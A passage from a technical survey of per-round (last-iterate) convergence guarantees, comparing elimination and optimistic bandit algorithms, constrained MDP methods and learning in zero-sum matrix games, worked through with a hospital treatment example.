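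A guarantee's name does not always show which kind it is. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) uses the optimisation term "last-iterate convergence", but its players learn an unknown game by playing it. Its main theorem has the same form as a ULI guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, it limits how far the strategies in use are from equilibrium in every round, with no horizon fixed in advance. If each player has d actions, after about d/ε² rounds, up to logarithmic factors, neither player can ever again gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

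## Choosing a bandit algorithm that meets the per-round limit

Some bandit algorithms that predate the ULI guarantee meet it. Liu and colleagues proved that several elimination algorithms keep the gap below a limit of order 1/√t in every round, up to logarithmic factors, and that optimistic algorithms such as UCB do not. Elimination algorithms permanently discard arms that look bad, whereas optimistic algorithms may try them again.

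### Successive elimination

Successive elimination, which Even-Dar and colleagues introduced, keeps a list of surviving arms and repeats three steps:

1. Pull the surviving arm with the fewest pulls so far, so that the survivors take turns.
2. Update that arm's average reward and the half-width of its confidence interval.
3. Drop every arm whose interval lies entirely below the interval of another survivor.

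In the version that Liu and colleagues analyse, the half-width after s pulls is

w(s) = √( ln(4Ks²/δ) / 2s )

for K arms. Like UBEV's intervals, these depend on the number of pulls and not on the round number, and with probability at least 1 − δ they all contain the true means for as long as the run lasts.

Many textbook versions need a fixed horizon. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* and *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) both put ln T into the width, and the survey lists having to know the horizon T in advance as a drawback of the method. Anyone who wants a limit without a fixed horizon should therefore check which width an implementation uses.

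For the two treatments and δ = 0.05, the half-width after s patients have had each treatment is w(s) = √(ln(160s²)/(2s)). The agent drops B if A's observed cure rate is higher by more than 2w(s). The observed difference will be close to the true gap of 0.2, so this happens when w(s) falls to about 0.1, which takes 940 patients on each treatment, or around 1,900 rounds in total, give or take a few hundred. The test results in about 190 fewer cures than giving every patient A.

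The agent takes longer to drop B if the observed difference happens to be smaller than the true difference of 0.2. As long as the confidence intervals contain the true means, the observed difference is at least 0.2 − 2w(s), so the agent will drop B by the time 4w(s) falls below 0.2. That happens after about 4,370 patients on each treatment, or round 8,740.

### Why every survivor is nearly as good as the best arm

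The best arm always survives while the intervals hold, because the upper end of its interval is at least μ\* and no arm's lower end can exceed μ\*. Every other survivor has a gap of at most about 4w(s), by the calculation just made for B. And since at most K arms have been taking turns, each survivor has had at least about t/K pulls by round t. Putting t/K into the formula for w gives a limit of order

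√( K ln(Kt/δ) / t )

on the gap of every survivor. The agent pulls only survivors, so the same limit applies to the gap in round t.

Liu and colleagues turn this into a general theorem. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the active arms in every round t include a best arm and all have gaps of at most a constant times f(δ, t). Then the algorithm has a ULI guarantee with a limit of order f(δ, t), whichever active arms it pulls.

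The explicit limit in their proof for successive elimination is √(14K ln(4Kt²/δ)/t). In the running example, it falls to 0.2 at about round 17,200 and is still 0.03 at round 1,000,000. So the agent typically drops B about nine times sooner than this limit requires.

### Phases and features

*Phased elimination* drops arms only at the end of a phase. In phase ℓ it pulls each survivor

m = 2^(2ℓ+1) · ln(4Kℓ²/δ)

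times, rounded up. It then drops every arm whose average over that phase is more than 2^(−ℓ) below the highest average. Each phase can detect gaps half as large as the previous one and takes about four times as many pulls. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) presents a similar scheme as the remedy for testing all arms for a fixed time and then committing to one, since a fixed test gives regret of order T^(2/3) when the gap is unknown.

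In the running example, the first three phases give each treatment to 41, 207 and 931 patients. The observed difference nearly always exceeds the third phase's threshold of 0.125, so the algorithm usually drops B when that phase ends, at round 2,358. In about one run in seven, it drops B after the second phase.

Phased elimination needs its intervals to hold only once per phase, and the number of phases grows like ln t, so the ln t in the limit becomes ln ln t. That gain is tiny over a million rounds. In this example it doesn't make up for discarding the data from earlier phases, and phased elimination gives B to about 240 more patients than successive elimination does.

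The designer can choose the order of the pulls within a phase. In the third phase, an agent that finishes with one treatment before starting the other gives B to 931 patients in a row. Alternating the treatments avoids this and leaves the guarantee unchanged.

The factor K makes these limits large when there are many arms. A *linear bandit*, in which an arm's mean reward is a weighted sum of its d features, avoids this factor because each pull also gives information about the other arms. In each phase, the linear version of the algorithm picks a small set of survivors, at most about 4d ln ln d + 16 of them, and chooses how often to pull each so that it can estimate every survivor's reward accurately. It then fits the weights by least squares and drops the arms with low estimated rewards. The limits depend on the number of arms only through a logarithm. For 1,000 dosing schedules described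 by five features, replacing K with d lets the algorithm reach a given limit in about 1/200 as many rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

This method still has to compare the arms one by one, which is impossible if the dose can take any value in a continuous range. Testing a grid of doses would take a number of points that grows exponentially with d, and the grid could miss the best dose. Liu and colleagues instead use a *barycentric spanner*, a set of at most d arms from which every other survivor can be built as a weighted sum with coefficients between −C and C, for a constant C above 1. If the algorithm's reward estimates for these few arms are accurate, its estimates for all the others are fairly accurate too. The survivors may span fewer dimensions as the run goes on, so the algorithm finds a new spanner in every phase, using a polynomial number of calls to an optimisation routine.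 The regret is of order d^(3/2)·√T, up to logarithmic factors, which is √d times the best possible. It is an open question whether an efficient algorithm can close that gap for arbitrary sets of arms.

### Letting another algorithm do the exploring

Elimination works only if the agent has good estimates for all surviving arms, and it can be difficult to design the pulls that supply them. Liu and colleagues show that an *adversarial* bandit algorithm, one built for rewards that an opponent may choose, can do the exploring instead. Their scheme runs this algorithm on the surviving arms for a phase, estimates each arm's total loss, and drops the arms whose estimates are clearly above the lowest.

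The estimates use *importance weighting*, which divides each observed loss by the probability with which the algorithm chose that arm and counts zero for the arms it did not choose. These estimates are correct on average but very noisy for arms the algorithm rarely pulls, and a good adversarial bandit algorithm soon pulls bad-looking arms only rarely.

The scheme therefore accepts only algorithms with a special regret bound. With high probability, the regret against each arm a over a phase of T rounds must be at most

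√(gT) − 2 · |error in the estimated total loss of a|,

where g depends on the algorithm, the arms and δ. A large error for the best arm would mean that the algorithm had done far better than the best arm, which can happen only by luck. The error for the best arm must therefore be small. For a worse arm, the error can hide at most about half of the true difference in total loss, and the other half is enough to expose the arm once the phase is long enough.

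EXP3.P, a variant of EXP3 with high-probability guarantees, meets this condition because it always gives every arm a small minimum probability. GeometricHedge.P does the same for linear bandits. Liu and colleagues obtain limits of the same order as those of phased elimination, but with very large constants. With two arms and δ = 0.05, the constants in their proof make the first phase 5.6 million rounds long, so an agent with a million patients would never drop an arm.

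The table lists the limits for all these algorithms.

| Algorithm | Arms | Limit on the gap in round t, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Successive elimination | K arms | √(K ln(Kt/δ) / t) |
| Phased elimination | K arms | √(K ln(K ln t/δ) / t) |
| EXP3.P with elimination | K arms | √(K ln(K ln t/δ) / t) |
| Phased elimination, linear version | K arms with d features | √(d ln(K ln t · ln d/δ) / t) |
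| GeometricHedge.P with elimination | K arms with d features | √(d ln(K ln t/δ) / t) |
| Phased elimination with a spanner | Infinitely many arms with d features | √(d³ ln(dt/δ) / t) |

### Why optimistic algorithms fail

UCB fails because the ln t in its bonus makes it keep returning to B forever, while any limit that falls to zero eventually drops below 0.2. Near round 1,000,000, the version of UCB in the running example gives B to about one patient in 20,000, in bunches of about four. Liu and colleagues note that variants of UCB with ln t in the bonus fail for the same reason.

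The algorithm lil'UCB has no ln t. After n pulls of an arm, its bonus is

U(n) = √( (ln ln n + ln(6/δ)) / n ),

with ln ln n replaced by zero for very small n. Its mistakes therefore stop, as its uniform-PAC bound requires, but with a gap of Δ the last one can come as late as order 1/Δ⁴.

In the proof by Liu and colleagues, the rewards of the two arms never vary, so every average is exact from the first pull. The algorithm doesn't know this and still adds its bonuses. It pulls the worse arm when

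U(pulls of the worse arm) − gap ≥ U(pulls of the better arm).

Each pull of the worse arm lowers its bonus slightly, until the bonus is smaller than the gap Δ and the algorithm never pulls that arm again. Just before the last pull, the bonus exceeds Δ by an amount of order Δ² at most. The algorithm makes that pull only after the better arm's bonus has shrunk to this amount. Since a bonus shrinks like one over the square root of the number of pulls, this takes on the order of 1/Δ⁴ pulls of the better arm.

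For a gap of 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the numbers are striking. After 160 pulls, the worse arm's bonus is 0.200185, which exceeds the gap by 0.000185. The better arm's bonus takes about 226 million rounds to fall that far, and only then does lil'UCB pull the worse arm for the 161st and last time. A limit of 5/√t would by then have fallen to 0.0003. Successive elimination with the same intervals would drop the worse arm at about round 1,330. (This example is an unlucky one, since the general formula in the proof gives only 8,400 rounds for this gap. The exact date depends on how narrowly the last bonus exceeds the gap.)

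Elimination gives the worse treatment to about 670 people. lil'UCB gives it to only 161, but one of them receives it after 226 million outcomes have been recorded. lil'UCB is the better choice if only the number of people harmed matters.

Adding a dropping rule to lil'UCB wouldn't help. After 160 pulls, the upper end of the worse arm's interval lies just above the better arm's true mean, so no valid interval for the better arm can ever lie entirely above the worse arm's interval. Successive elimination avoids this problem by pulling every remaining arm in turn, which keeps narrowing a doubtful arm's interval until there is enough evidence to decide whether to drop it.

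The result applies to any optimistic algorithm with a bonus of similar form, including UBEV in the bandit case. It rules out limits that fall faster than about t^(−1/4). It is unknown whether lil'UCB meets a ULI guarantee with some slower rate.

### A gap that falls like 1/t on average

The randomised algorithm 1/2-Tsallis-INF achieves its expected gap of order 1/t without ever dropping an arm. It uses importance-weighted loss estimates to set the probability of each arm. If L(a) is the amount by which arm a's estimated total loss exceeds the lowest one, the probability of a is

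p(a) = 4 / ( αL(a)/√t + 2/√p_best )²,

where α is a setting between 0 and 1 and p_best is the probability of the arm with the lowest estimate. In the running example, L(B) is about 0.2t late in the run. With α close to 1, the probability of B is then roughly 100/t, or one in 10,000 at round 1,000,000.

This calculation ignores the noise in the loss estimates, and that noise makes the proof difficult. When the algorithm chooses B with probability one in 10,000, a single failure on B adds 10,000 to its estimated total loss. Zhan and colleagues show that the noise can be as large as the difference the algorithm must detect. Their bound on the expected gap holds even if several arms tie for best, and they prove that this algorithm cannot achieve a rate faster than 1/t when the best arm is unique.

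They also ran the algorithm 5,000 times for a million rounds each, on five arms with mean losses from 0.1 to 0.5. From round 1,000 onwards, the average gap fell as t^(−0.989), very close to the predicted rate. However, the constants in the proven bound are far too large for the bound to be useful in a run of this length.

An expected gap that falls as 1/t does not give a ULI guarantee, even though 1/t falls faster than 1/√t. By Markov's inequality, an expected gap of c/t means that the policy gap exceeds x in round t with probability at most c/(xt). These bounds sum to infinity over all rounds, so they don't limit the chance that the gap exceeds x in some round. The algorithm never stops returning to the worse arm, so the realised gap is certain to breach any limit that falls to zero. A patient who arrives in round 900,000 may still find the expected gap more relevant, since it limits their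 own risk averaged over all possible runs.

### What elimination costs

Liu and colleagues expect optimistic algorithms to lose less than ULI algorithms at first and more later, once the ULI algorithms have dropped every bad arm. They leave finding the turning point to future work, but the running example gives a rough estimate. UCB has given B to about 50 ln t patients by a late round t. Successive elimination stops giving B after about 940 patients, a number UCB reaches only after about 140 million patients in total. At round 1,000,000, UCB has lost about 140 cures and elimination about 190.

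A small change in elimination's losses moves the crossover a long way, because UCB's losses grow so slowly. If the hospital wants δ = 0.0005 instead of 0.05, elimination gives B to about 1,190 patients and the crossover comes after round 23 billion. With the narrower intervals of lil'UCB, elimination gives B to about 670 patients and the crossover comes near round 600,000. There is no crossover between elimination and lil'UCB itself in the example with fixed rewards, because lil'UCB pulls the worse arm fewer times in total.

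Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*. They study two arms with normally distributed rewards and a known horizon T. For large T, an agent that alternates between the arms, then commits to one, and does reasonably well on every problem has expected regret of at least about 4 ln T/Δ, while UCB achieves 2 ln T/Δ. The alternating agent compares two equally uncertain averages, whereas UCB pulls the better arm so often that almost all the uncertainty is about the worse one. UCB therefore needs only half as many pulls of the worse arm.

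The two conclusions differ because they assume different failure probabilities. To keep expected regret logarithmic, the agent must make a wrong final choice less likely as T grows, which requires a longer test. Elimination then never catches up with UCB. A ULI algorithm keeps δ fixed, so its test doesn't get longer as T grows, but it has a fixed chance of permanently eliminating the best arm. The crossover that Liu and colleagues expect therefore occurs only in runs where the guarantee holds.

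In simulations with a gap of 0.2, Garivier and colleagues even found the reverse order. Their elimination-type strategy did very well at short horizons and fell behind only when TΔ² was much larger than 10, that is, far beyond 250 rounds. But they adjusted the strategy's threshold to each horizon, so it could commit on little evidence when the horizon was short. An agent with a fixed δ of 0.05 cannot do that, so these results don't locate the turning point for ULI algorithms.

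In other comparisons, elimination raises regret by a constant factor at most. The survey on multi-player bandits reports that successive elimination has higher regret than UCB and Thompson sampling by a constant factor. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) tested Thompson sampling against two elimination variants on a problem where information about each choice arrives gradually, averaging results over 5,000 runs. Thompson sampling did at least as well as the better variant in every setting, and did better when the early information was moderately useful.

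The number of arms also affects regret. *Efficient-UCBV* (2017) notes that pulling all surviving arms equally often leads to very high regret when there are many arms with equally small gaps. Its algorithm keeps the dropping rule but always pulls the survivor with the highest upper confidence bound, so it gives up the turn-taking that the ULI proof for successive elimination relies on. Garivier and colleagues instead consider pulling the best-looking arm more often during the test. With K arms, if all the others are equally bad, long-run regret is then at most 1 + 1/√(K − 1) times the lowest possible, or about a third more with ten arms.

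### When the arms change

All these guarantees assume that each arm's rewards keep the same distribution. If B became the better treatment after the agent had dropped it at round 1,900, successive elimination would never try it again. UCB eventually would, but around round 1,000,000 it tries B only about once every 80,000 patients. Exploring with an adversarial algorithm doesn't remove the problem, because the dropping rule still assumes fixed distributions.

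*Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) combines elimination with UCB for environments that change. The agent pulls several arms per round, one chosen by an elimination routine from a pool of candidates for the best arm and the rest chosen by UCB. It averages only the observations in the current window. The elimination routine uses only data from its own pulls, so that data accumulates at the same rate for every arm it compares. The paper uses this design to prove a regret bound. For 1/2-Tsallis-INF, the regret bound still holds when the environment changes, but the 1/t rate does not.

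## Per-round limits in tasks with many steps, safety constraints or opponents

An agent could apply elimination to an episodic task by treating each policy as an arm, but there are too many policies to try them all. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, there are A^(SH) policies that assign one action to each state and step. Ten states, five actions and ten steps give 5^100, or about 8 × 10^69, policies.

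However, different policies can take the same actions in the same states, so an episode that shows where those actions lead is evidence about all of those policies. Liu and colleagues use this overlap to extend elimination to episodic tasks with finitely many states.

### Eliminating whole policies

Their algorithm assumes that the agent knows the rewards and has to learn only the transition probabilities. Like phased elimination for bandits, it runs in ever longer phases. Each phase has three stages:

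1. The agent explores. It ignores the real rewards and gives itself a bonus for each action it knows little about. Before every episode it picks the surviving policy with the highest estimated total bonus, and follows that policy.
2. The agent estimates. It combines the transition probabilities it has just learned with the real rewards and calculates a value for every surviving policy.
3. The agent eliminates. It drops every policy whose estimated value is too far below the best one.

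For an action that the agent has taken n times in a given state at a given step, the bonus is

b = H√(2S ln ι / n) + 2HS ln ι / (3n),

where ι is proportional to the number of policies. Only the logarithm of that number enters, so 8 × 10^69 policies contribute about 161 to ln ι.

The error in a policy's estimated value is at most the total bonus the policy would collect in an average episode. The agent always follows the surviving policy with the largest estimated bonus, so when that bonus is small, the value estimates for all surviving policies are accurate. The bonuses shrink as visits accumulate, and their sum over T episodes grows only like √T, so the error falls like 1/√T.

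The agent explores only with surviving policies, so exploration never breaks the per-round limit. This works because a policy's value depends only on the states it reaches, so the agent can judge the good policies without playing bad ones.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap of the policy in use in every episode t is at most of order

√(S³AH⁵ / t) · ln(tSAH/δ).

This limit is near-optimal in its dependence on t, but not in its dependence on the size of the task. For S = 10, A = 5, H = 10 and δ = 0.05, with the hidden constant set to 1, the limit is

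22,361 · ln(10,000t) / √t.

No gap in this task can exceed 10, so the limit excludes nothing until it falls below 10, at about episode five billion. It takes about 660 billion episodes to fall to 1.

A comparison with the uniform-PAC algorithm UBEV shows how much of this comes from the per-round requirement. The per-round limit implies a mistake bound of order S³AH⁵/ε², while UBEV's is of order SAH⁴/ε² for small ε. Ignoring logarithms, the first bound is larger by a factor of S²H, which is 1,000 in this example. Nobody has shown that a per-round limit must increase the mistake bound this much, and Liu and colleagues describe the dependence on S and H as suboptimal.

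Computation is a harder obstacle, because the algorithm goes through its list of surviving policies before every episode. A computer that evaluated a billion policies per second would need more than 10^53 years to go through the full list once. UBEV avoids this list by planning backwards from the last step, but it is an optimistic algorithm, and optimistic algorithms cannot have a near-optimal ULI guarantee even in bandits. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for an efficient method that eliminates single actions instead of whole policies. They also point out that listing policies cannot work when the number of states is infinite, even if the rewards and transitions are linear in a few features.

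Liu and colleagues conjecture that there may be a fundamental barrier to combining a ULI guarantee with a bound that grows only logarithmically with the episode length H. They tried to turn a PAC algorithm with such a bound into a ULI algorithm by running it with tolerances ε, ε/2, ε/4 and so on. But each new run has to explore again, and they found no way to use the results of one run to keep the policies in the next run good.

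The guarantee also averages over starting states. If one patient in a thousand arrives with a rare condition and the agent's policy loses all 10 units of value for those patients, the gap is only 0.01. A hospital that cares about every type of patient would need a separate limit for each starting state.

### When a safe episode cancels an unsafe one

In many tasks, the agent must meet a requirement while it earns reward. A *constrained* Markov decision process represents this requirement with a second signal, whose expected total under the policy must reach a threshold. The agent can then fall short in an episode by earning too little reward or by violating the constraint.

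Suppose a hospital requires that at least 90 per cent of patients avoid severe side effects, and that it can choose between three doses.

| Dose | Cured | Free of severe side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 100% |
| Standard | 70% | 90% |
| High | 80% | 80% |

The standard dose is the best one that meets the requirement. The high dose misses the requirement by 0.1, and its cure rate is 0.1 above that of the standard dose. The low dose meets the requirement with 0.1 to spare, and its cure rate is 0.1 below that of the standard dose. If an agent alternates between the high and low doses, the signed differences from the requirement and from the standard dose's cure rate each add up to zero after every second patient.

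Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, use this kind of alternation to criticise the usual regret bounds for constrained tasks. Those bounds limit the signed totals, which the field calls *weak* regret. *Strong* regret adds up only the positive parts:

- strong reward regret is the sum of max(0, V\* − V^π), where V\* is the value of the best policy that meets the constraints;
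- strong violation is the sum of max(0, threshold − the policy's expected constraint signal).

After a million patients, the alternating agent has a strong reward regret of 50,000 and a strong violation of 50,000. The distinction doesn't arise in an unconstrained task, because no policy can beat the best one, so every gap is at least zero.

Strong regret still measures the policy in use rather than the dose each patient receives. If the agent tossed a coin between the high and the low dose for every patient, each patient would have a 70 per cent chance of being cured and a 90 per cent chance of avoiding side effects, averaged over the two doses. Both strong regret totals would be zero, even though half the patients would get the high dose.

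### Why the policies oscillate

The alternation resembles what common algorithms do. *Primal-dual* methods attach a price λ to each constraint and maximise

reward + λ · (constraint signal − threshold).

The method raises λ when the policy violates the constraint and lowers it when the policy satisfies the constraint by a margin. If the policy is unsafe, λ rises until the policy becomes safe. By then λ is too high and the policy is overcautious, so λ falls until the policy is unsafe again. The average of the policies approaches the best safe policy, but the policy in use can keep oscillating around it.

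Müller and colleagues damp the oscillation by adding a small reward for randomness in the policy and a small penalty on λ², both multiplied by a factor τ. The modified problem has a single solution, and the updates converge to it. A smaller τ brings this solution closer to the original one but weakens the damping. Algorithms based on linear programming could already limit strong regret, but primal-dual methods need less computation and are easier to scale up. In simple simulated tasks, the damped method had sublinear strong regret, unlike the undamped methods.

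The proven bound on strong regret over K episodes is of order K^0.93, so the bound on the average per episode falls only as K^(−0.07), and reducing it tenfold takes about 10^14 times as many episodes. The uniform-PAC algorithm of Kitamura and colleagues, from the same year, improves the exponent to 6/7, so a tenfold reduction takes 10^7 times as many episodes.

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, add a safety margin to the damping. In the dosing example, the agent might aim to keep 95 per cent of patients free of severe side effects when the rule requires only 90, and reduce the margin as it learns. For weak regret, a large margin in some episodes can offset violations in others. Strong violation doesn't allow this offsetting, so Zuo and colleagues make the margin shrink no faster than the errors it has to cover.

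One algorithm keeps total strong violation constant up to logarithmic factors, with strong reward regret of order T^(5/6) over T episodes, and the policy in use provably converges. Other algorithms achieve strong regret and violation of order √T, but only their average policy is guaranteed to converge. Over a million episodes, leaving out constants, T^(5/6) is 100,000 and √T is 1,000. With current methods, requiring the policy itself to converge therefore raises the bound on reward regret by a factor of about a hundred.

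Like any total, this one doesn't restrict timing, so a limit of 50 would allow the high dose for the last 500 patients in the trial.

### One final policy for a large constrained task

All these results for constrained tasks assume a task small enough for the agent to keep separate counts for every state. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. The intended application is robotics, where good average behaviour during training is not enough because engineers train a controller and then deploy a single policy, not the average.

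In each iteration of their algorithm, the agent collects episodes, makes optimistic estimates of the current policy's reward and constraint values, shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated value, and adjusts the Lagrange multipliers λ. The algorithm uses the same damping terms as Müller and colleagues. At each update, the agent can either use only fresh episodes from the current policy or add one new episode to all the earlier data.

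The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- Some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin of at least ξ. The agent need not know this policy. (Researchers call this the Slater condition.)
- The task has a structure that lets the agent generalise between states. In the simpler version, rewards, constraint signals and transition probabilities are all linear in d_c known features. In the general version, the agent has a class of functions rich enough to contain the immediate signal plus the expected value of any function of the next state.
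- The policy can follow the updates closely. It chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of d_a features, and these features must nearly reproduce the estimated differences in value between actions. The remaining error is ε_act.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's reward shortfall and its violation of each constraint are then at most of order

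ε + H^(5/3) · ε_act^(1/3) / ξ^(1/3),

up to logarithmic factors. The table shows how many episodes this takes when ε_act is zero, with I constraints. For the general version, d_E is the eluder dimension of the function class and h measures how finely the algorithm has to divide up the states and actions.

| Data in each update | Linear features | General function class |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes so far | d_c(d_c² + d_a) · I⁴H¹⁶ / (ξ⁶ε⁶) | d_E(d_E²h + d_a) · I⁴H¹⁶ / (ξ⁶ε⁶) |
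| Fresh episodes only | d_c³ · I⁶H²⁶ / (ξ¹⁰ε¹⁰) | d_E³h · I⁶H²⁶ / (ξ¹⁰ε¹⁰) |

The main advance is that the bound does not depend on the number of states. In small tasks, the method also improves the dependence on accuracy from 1/ε¹⁴, which Müller and colleagues obtained, to 1/ε⁶. Their proof let λ range up to about 1/ε and therefore needed a damping factor τ of order ε². Tran and colleagues show that a fixed range for λ is enough. This permits stronger damping, with τ of order ε, so the policy settles sooner.

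These guarantees still require far too many episodes to be practical. With five features of each kind, one constraint, ten steps, ξ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the best entry in the table comes to about 10^24 episodes, before constants and logarithms. Halving ε multiplies that number by 64, whereas the known lower bound, of order 1/ε², grows only fourfold. The error also scales with the cube root of ε_act, so even a slightly imperfect policy class matters. With the same H and ξ, an ε_act of 0.001 leaves an error of about 4.6 out of a possible 10, however many episodes the agent collects.

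This is also a weaker kind of guarantee than ULI because it covers only the policy after the last update, with the step size and damping chosen in advance to suit ε. An agent could violate the constraints throughout training and still satisfy the guarantee. That is acceptable for a robot that trains in a simulator or a closed hall, but not for a clinical trial in which each training episode involves treating a patient.

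Tran and colleagues also ran the algorithm for 15,000 updates on a small artificial task whose best policy they could calculate exactly. The damped version settled faster and fluctuated much less than the undamped one. They plotted single runs because averaging can hide the oscillation when some runs are above the target while others are below it. Comparing the fluctuations within each of 30 runs supported the same conclusion.

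### Why good averages can come from bad strategies

A primal-dual method is a game in which the policy maximises the Lagrangian and the Lagrange multiplier minimises it. The policy and multiplier can cycle, and so can the strategies of two agents that learn against each other.

In a *zero-sum matrix game*, one player picks a row i, the other picks a column j, and the row player loses an expected amount A(i, j) that the column player wins. Both may randomise. If x and y are their randomised strategies, write A(x, y) for the expected loss. The *duality gap* of the pair is

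gap(x, y) = max over y′ of A(x, y′) − min over x′ of A(x′, y).

In a two-player zero-sum game, the duality gap is the total that the players could gain if each switched to the best reply to the other's current strategy. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. If the column player has only one action, the game is a bandit and the duality gap is the ordinary policy gap.

Low regret brings the average strategies close to equilibrium, by a short calculation. Over T rounds, the two players' regrets are

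R_row = Σ A(x_t, y_t) − min over x′ of Σ A(x′, y_t),

R_col = max over y′ of Σ A(x_t, y′) − Σ A(x_t, y_t).

When we add them, the losses that actually occurred cancel. Dividing by T and writing x̄ and ȳ for the average strategies gives

gap(x̄, ȳ) = (R_row + R_col) / T.

Cai and colleagues prove this identity for a wider family of games with many players. If both regrets grow like √T, the gap of the averages falls like 1/√T.

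The identity doesn't limit the gap in any single round, so the strategies in use can still cycle, as in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example.

### Equilibrium play starves the opponent of information

Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, asked how fast the strategies in use can converge when the players are *uncoupled*, meaning that they do not communicate and each sees only the payoff from its own action. Their answer is that convergence is strictly slower than for the averages. The proof uses a game in which the row player loses 1 with these probabilities and 0 otherwise:

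| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2/3 − u | 1/3 + u |
| Row 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The number u is small, and the players don't know whether it is positive or negative. In equilibrium, the column player plays each column half the time, whatever u is, and the row player chooses row 1 with probability 1/(2 − 6u), which is about 0.515 for u = 0.01 and 0.485 for u = −0.01.

If the column player chooses column 1 with probability 1/2 + v, row 1 loses with probability 1/2 + v/3 − 2uv and row 2 with probability 1/2 − v/3. The unknown u appears only in the product uv, so the row player can learn less about u the closer the column player is to the equilibrium, v = 0. At equilibrium, both rows lose half the time and the row player learns nothing about u.

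A rough calculation shows that the limit on the gap cannot be below order T^(−1/4) after T rounds. The row player needs on the order of 1/(uv)² rounds to detect an effect of size uv. To keep the gap below a limit f, the column player must keep v below about f, and the row player must know u to within about f. This requires at least 1/f⁴ rounds.

If the players only had to produce good averages, the column player could explore with v = 1/2 in every round, and about 1/f² rounds would be enough, for the familiar rate of T^(−1/2). A limit on the expected gap in each round gives an intermediate rate of T^(−1/3). The column player could then explore with v = 1/2 in a random fraction f of the rounds, and the row player would need about 1/f³ rounds. These large deviations are rare enough to keep the average over runs low, but a limit that must hold in every round of a run rules them out.

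The theorem shows that no algorithm can keep the root-mean-square gap below t^(−1/4)/236 on all these games. This bound is only about 0.00013 at round 1,000,000, so the theorem settles the rate but not how large the gap must be in practice.

The 2025 paper also gives two algorithms with the right rate, but neither fully solves the problem. In one, the players use a shared random number to explore in the same rounds, and otherwise play the averages learned so far. The other must know the number of rounds in advance to set its damping.

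Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, removed both restrictions. Each player adds a penalty proportional to −Σ ln p(a), where p(a) is the probability of action a. The penalty grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, so every action keeps some chance of being chosen. The players reduce the penalty's weight roughly as t^(−1/4). With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in every round t is of order t^(−1/4), up to a logarithmic factor. The same rate holds for games with several successive moves.

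The 2026 paper doesn't calculate the constants but says they would be large in theory. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* derives from the proof that the bound grows like d² for d actions per player. With ten actions, reaching a gap of 0.1 would take on the order of 10^12 rounds.

### What seeing the opponent's action changes

In the game with the unknown u, a row player who sees the column player's choices can keep separate records for the two columns. The loss rate in the rounds with row 1 and column 1 is 2/3 − u, so the row player can learn u from those rounds even if the column player is at equilibrium. Players often can see these choices. Companies see their competitors' prices, and a system that learns from human preferences has a record of both options it asked a person to compare.

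The extra information doesn't make the problem easy. Hait and colleagues show why elimination fails, with a game in which the row player's expected losses are as follows:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | −u |
| Row 3 | 0 | u | 0 |

Here u is small, positive and unknown. Row 3 with column 3 has a gap of 2u, but playing that pair reveals nothing about u. To learn u, the players have to try row 2 with column 3 or row 3 with column 2, which both have a gap of more than 1. If the players eliminate those two pairs as clearly bad, they can never find out how good row 3 with column 3 is. A bandit agent doesn't face this problem, because it learns about an arm by pulling it.

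The obvious alternative, playing the best strategy found so far and exploring at random with some probability p, is too slow because the players may see some row-column pairs only when both explore at once. If each player has d actions, such a pair comes up with probability of order p²/d² in each round, so after t rounds the estimate of its payoff has an error of about d/(p√t). Exploring also adds about p to the gap in every round. The error and this added gap are equal when p is √d · t^(−1/4), and Hait and colleagues prove that the strategy's gap is of order √d · t^(−1/4).

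Their own algorithm never eliminates an action, but it gives actions that look bad a very small probability. It works in periods, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of each period, both players estimate every entry of the payoff table from the previous period's data, add the logarithmic penalty to the estimated game, and find the equilibrium. They keep the resulting strategies until the period ends, so the strategies change only about ln t times over t rounds.

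The penalty matters because the players have little data on actions they rarely choose. The equilibrium condition guarantees that the less often a player chooses an action, the smaller the player's estimated gain from switching to it. This offsets the larger estimation error for rare actions. The argument also requires that an action's probability not rise too sharply from one period to the next, and most of the technical work is proving that it rises by a factor of at most 16d.

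With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in every round t is at most of order

d² · √( ln(d ln t / δ) / t ).

Hait and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated security games, in which a defender protects targets against attackers. The games had 61 × 21 and 39 × 35 actions. Over ten million rounds, the algorithm reached a lower gap, averaged over ten runs, than all five alternatives tested, two of them by Fiegel and colleagues.

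*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence* reduces the factor d² to √d, which matches the lower bound for bandits up to logarithmic factors. Each player runs a hidden learner and plays a weighted average of that learner's past strategies, so the strategy in use performs as well as the average. Each phase starts with the strategies from the previous phase, which keep a large weight in the average while the hidden learners improve. If the gap of these starting strategies is at most e, the gap stays below 1.25e throughout the phase and ends below e/2.

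The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the number of actions.

| What each player sees | What the guarantee limits | Best rate | Rounds needed for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Gap of the average strategies | t^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| Own payoff | Expected gap in each round | t^(−1/3) | 1 million |
| Own payoff | Gap in every round, with high probability | t^(−1/4) | 100 million |
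| Payoff and opponent's action | Gap in every round, with high probability | t^(−1/2) | 10,000 |

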